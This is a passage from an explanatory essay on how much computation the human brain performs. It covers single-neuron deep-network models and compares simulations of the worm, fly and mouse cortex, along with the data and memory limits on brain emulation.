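Recent work has not narrowed the range, and much of it relies on Carlsmith. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same figure but raises it to 10²⁴ operations a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ a second, because the brain is so efficient. That estimate could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ as a "deliberately rough yardstick" and says that how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". The agreement among these works is weak evidence because two of the three started from Carlsmith's report.

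*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) makes a separate estimate of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and 6.24 × 10¹⁸ by a second method. The first range follows from 86 billion neurons each needing 1,000 to 10,000 operations per step and taking 1,000 to 2,000 steps a second, the fastest rate at which a neuron could fire. That rate is sensible for designing hardware that must never fall behind, but real neurons fire about a thousand times less often, so the result is a poor guide to what a brain normally does.

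### Which biological details matter

The estimates span so many powers of ten because nobody knows how much of the brain's biology a model can leave out. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 study of whole-brain simulation, estimated the cost at different levels of detail. Carlsmith lists these figures:

| What the simulation keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| The activity of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
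| The spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemistry of metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Carlsmith expects the answer to be near the top of this table because whatever happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. Some signals are not spikes, such as *neuromodulators*, chemicals that spread through tissue and alter the activity of whole groups of neurons. But most of these work slowly, and a quantity that changes once a second needs far fewer updates than one that changes every millisecond.

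This is a good argument, though it leaves open how much chemistry a model needs to get the signals right. Simulations of the roughly 30 neurons that control the rhythm of a crab's stomach show that very different synapse strengths and cell properties can produce nearly the same rhythm, so a model may not need exact values. But the neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith that the details help the real circuit change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models cannot do. Whether a detail matters depends on which behaviour the model is meant to reproduce.

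### A deep network for a single neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the complexity of one neuron by how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. Nobody can record all the inputs and outputs of a living neuron, so they used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. The model includes the cell's branching *dendrites*, which receive its inputs, and many kinds of channels through which charged particles cross its membrane. They fed the model random patterns of incoming spikes and trained networks to predict, for each millisecond, the cell's voltage and whether it would fire.

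As a check, they first tried a very simple model neuron that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, and a network with a single hidden unit could imitate it. The pyramidal cell needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and another in which it did not, this network assigned the higher spike probability to the correct one 99.1 percent of the time. It also accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

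They then removed one type of receptor, called NMDA, from the model cell. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units now did just as well. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the local voltage, which neighbouring synapses also affect, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch can therefore have a combined effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Without the receptors, most of this interaction disappears.

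*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* puts the seven-layer network's size at 9.2 million parameters (adjustable numbers). With one multiplication and one addition per parameter, a thousand times a second, the network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons needed such a network, the total would be about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's best guess.

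Beniaguev and colleagues warned that their measure was only an upper bound, because a smaller network might do as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes such a network. It has an internal memory that fades over time, as a neuron's voltage does, and it matched the same cell about as accurately with roughly 8,000 parameters. The table compares several models, assuming two operations per parameter for both networks. The computing requirements of the two classic models in the first rows come from Carlsmith.

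| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Adds inputs and fires at a threshold | 5,000–13,000 | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the membrane's channels | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Spieler and colleagues' network | about 1.6 × 10⁷ | about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | about 2 × 10²¹ |

A better choice of network thus made the model about a thousand times smaller, even though the neuron it modeled was the same. Much of the original size came from using a network badly suited to the task. The neuron is still not simple, since Spieler and colleagues needed around 20 memory units where traditional models often have one or two. The comparison also doesn't settle how complex living neurons are. As the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex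 Is a Single Neuron?* (2021), it compares one model with another, and a real neuron might do more.

Even a perfect imitation would not show that the brain uses all this complexity. Carlsmith notes that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, though a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues propose testing the question more directly by training a single neuron to do something useful, such as recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher estimates.

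### What researchers have simulated

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. Simulating every neuron with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, at 1.2 × 10⁶ FLOP/s each, would take about 3.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. A single graphics processor from before 2020 could do nearly 300,000 times as much. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. Models have since improved. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), some with simulated bodies now reproduce specific behaviours, but there is still no complete simulated worm.

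Researchers lack data on how each neuron responds and how strongly it affects the others. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but the same map is compatible with many different patterns of activity. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

Philip Shiu and collaborators used a wiring map of the fruit fly brain to build a model with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which they described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (*Nature*, 2024). Each model neuron simply adds up its inputs, which slowly leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The map sets the strength of each connection, and the chemical each neuron is predicted to release determines whether it excites or inhibits others. When the researchers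 activated the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. They also used the model to study grooming.

The fly model needs only about 1.6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, or 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one graphics processor can now simulate an insect's whole nervous system. The model's success with very crude neurons is good evidence that wiring determines a lot about feeding and grooming. It is much weaker evidence about behaviour that depends on learning, hunger or mood, because the model's fixed wiring and identical, simple neurons leave out most of what changes inside a fly.

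The company Eon, where Shiu works, has since connected the model to a simulated fly body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reprints the announcement, in which Eon says that the original model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. Giving the model a body is worthwhile because a fly's movements change what it senses next. But such a demonstration is hard to interpret without knowing which movements come from the brain model and which come from programs already built into the body. The model also treats all neurons as alike, so "upload" is a very strong word for it.

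The largest detailed simulation is of a mouse's cortex. In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a model with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, as GeekWire reported. It divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, with a separate voltage in each. The team ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with more than 158,000 nodes and a top speed of 4.42 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds.

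These figures give a rough upper limit on the cost of simulating a brain in this much detail:

1. In 32 seconds Fugaku can perform at most 32 × 4.42 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.
2. Divided among 10 million neurons, that is 1.4 × 10¹² operations per neuron for each second of activity.
3. For 10¹¹ neurons, a simulation in real time would need about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP/s.

The computing power actually needed is probably lower, because supercomputers rarely reach their top speed. Even so, it could easily be millions of times Carlsmith's best guess. The two figures are compatible because the first is for reproducing the voltage in every branch of every neuron, while Carlsmith's is for doing the same tasks as the brain.

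The run was mainly a test of feasibility. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the activity it shows as a resting state, so the simulated cortex was not solving a problem. The model's connections cannot change with experience, it lacks neuromodulators, and its sensory input is not very detailed. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute said that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but he warned that a simulation can run successfully and still be wrong or incomplete.

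### Where computing power was the obstacle

Computing power was never the main obstacle to simulating the worm's brain, and it is no longer one for the fly's. It was an obstacle for the mouse's, but the supercomputer Fugaku has partly removed it. Zanichelli and colleagues say the main hardware problems at the scale of mammals are now the amount of memory and the speed at which processors exchange data. Memory can matter more than speed, as an older example from Carlsmith shows. Eugene Izhikevich once ran a simulation with so many synapses that storing their strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the brain's anatomy at every step.

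Data are now a more serious limit than computing power. Mapping the worm's neurons originally cost an estimated $16,500 each, and recent work on young zebrafish has cut this to about $100. At that price, a wiring map alone would cost $7 billion for a mouse's 70 million neurons and $8.6 trillion for a person's 86 billion. Mammalian neurons are also harder to trace.

Matching a brain's performance differs from simulating a brain because the computer can use any method that works. In 2020, a graphics processor with about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost roughly $10,000, so ten of them, for $100,000, had the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. But nobody had a program that would make those processors as capable as a person, and finding one can itself take a great deal of computing. One image-recognition network in Carlsmith's report uses 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it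 took 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. Researchers can therefore have enough computing power to run a program long before they have enough to find it.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between matching and simulating with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make something up, whereas a faithful model of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report having none. They call only the brain model an *emulation*, because it produces the same behaviour as the writer's brain through the same internal causes.

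Explaining the brain takes more than simulating it. Jonas and Kording had a complete simulation of a microprocessor and still could not work out how it operated using the usual methods of neuroscience. Researchers with a simulated brain that behaved exactly like a person would be in a similar position, though they would have much better access to it than to a living brain.

### How more computing helps explanation

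That access is the best reason to think that faster computers will help explain the brain. Researchers can't get definite predictions from a theory about millions of interacting neurons until they can calculate what the neurons would do. With enough computing power, they can simulate the theory, compare the result with an experiment, and change one part to see the effect.

Beniaguev and colleagues did this on a small scale when they removed the NMDA receptors from their model cell. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) extends this approach to networks of the type of neuron that Spieler and colleagues designed, varying how many timescales of memory each neuron has while keeping the wiring fixed. No one can do that in an animal. The approach could show whether complicated neurons make a network better at a task or merely harder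 to simulate.

Large models can also bring separate findings together. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* describes a detailed model of part of a young rat's cortex, in which researchers recreated five published laboratory experiments under a single set of conditions. They adjusted the model using two of the experiments and extended three beyond the original work. Fitting one model to several experiments is much harder than building a new model for each, so it better tests whether the account of the circuit is right.

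Such tests are limited by the data available. A model with millions of adjustable numbers can often reproduce a recording even if it works differently from the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that recordings of undisturbed activity are often not enough to determine those numbers. Researchers also need to switch particular neurons on or off in living animals and check whether the model responds the same way. A faster computer lets them make more predictions, but they still need an experiment to check each one.
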